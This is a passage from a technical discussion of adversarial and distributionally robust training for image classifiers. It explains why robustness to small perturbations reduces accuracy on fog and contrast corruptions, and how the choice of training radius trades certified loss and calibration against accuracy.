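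Suppose a network recognises a class by a feature whose strength is 1 when present and 0 when absent. Ordinary training might set the decision threshold at 0.2. If changes of up to 0.4 must not affect the decision, the threshold has to lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Noise that raises an absent feature to 0.3 then no longer causes an error, but the network now misses a present feature that fog has reduced to 0.3. A larger training radius forces the threshold higher, which fits the steady decline on fog and contrast in the table.

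The same pattern appears without worst-case training. Kireev and colleagues trained a network only on images with random Gaussian noise, and its accuracy fell to 71.5% in fog and 58.4% under contrast changes. In *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, the Push-Pull network has the highest mean accuracy on CIFAR-10-C (70.3%) but the lowest accuracy on both fog and contrast. Resistance to small pixel changes therefore seems to cause the lower accuracy on fog and contrast, whether or not the network was trained on the worst-case changes.

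Adversarial training can avoid the loss in fog. AdvProp trains on adversarial pictures but gives them their own normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal signals. It scored 88.2% in fog, almost the same as ordinary training, and improved accuracy on Gaussian noise from 47.1% to 77.0%. Its accuracy under contrast changes fell to 68.6%, a smaller drop than with standard adversarial training. DR-DG perturbs features instead of pixels, so its effect on each corruption may differ from these results. RLAT also perturbs features, but this did not help. It scored 76.7% in fog and 62.6% under contrast changes.

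### Certified loss and the choice of radius

More recent work has combined worst-case training with other methods. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) adds class prototypes to adversarial training. Its mean accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 0.57 points higher than that of the next best method, plain adversarial training. *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) adds a Wasserstein worst-case objective to three versions of Mixup and evaluates them on corrupted CIFAR images. It measures accuracy and calibration (how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy), but not how the worst-case loss in a ball changes.

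Calibration helps explain how certified loss can improve while accuracy falls. In Kireev and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training at radius 1/255 reduced the calibration error on CIFAR-10-C from 16.6% to 10.8%. The error tended to keep falling at larger radii, even where accuracy also fell. They note that a classifier which gives every class equal probability is perfectly calibrated, at least when the classes are equally common. It also has a certified cross-entropy of only ln K at every radius, where K is the number of classes. A larger training radius can therefore reduce both calibration error and certified loss by making the network less confident, even while it misclassifies more corrupted images.

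At small radii there may be no trade-off on average. Accuracy under corruption rises up to ε = 0.1, so if certified loss falls as soon as worst-case training begins, both could improve up to that point. Beyond it, reducing certified loss further would lower accuracy under corruption. This is an inference from two separate lines of work, since Kireev and colleagues did not compute certified loss. Their radius is also a distance between pixels, whereas DR-DG's is F times ρ_adv, so the best ε cannot be converted into a value of F.

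A direct test would train DR-DG over a wider range of F, including values below the 0.25 used for PACS, and report certified error and mean accuracy for each corruption. Held-out corruptions could guide the choice of F. Kireev and colleagues tried this for ε with the four extra corruptions, which selected the same radius as the 15 test corruptions for both RLAT and Euclidean adversarial training on both datasets. An average over corruptions can still obscure performance under the conditions that matter most to a user. A camera that often works in fog may need a much smaller radius than one whose main problem is sensor noise.
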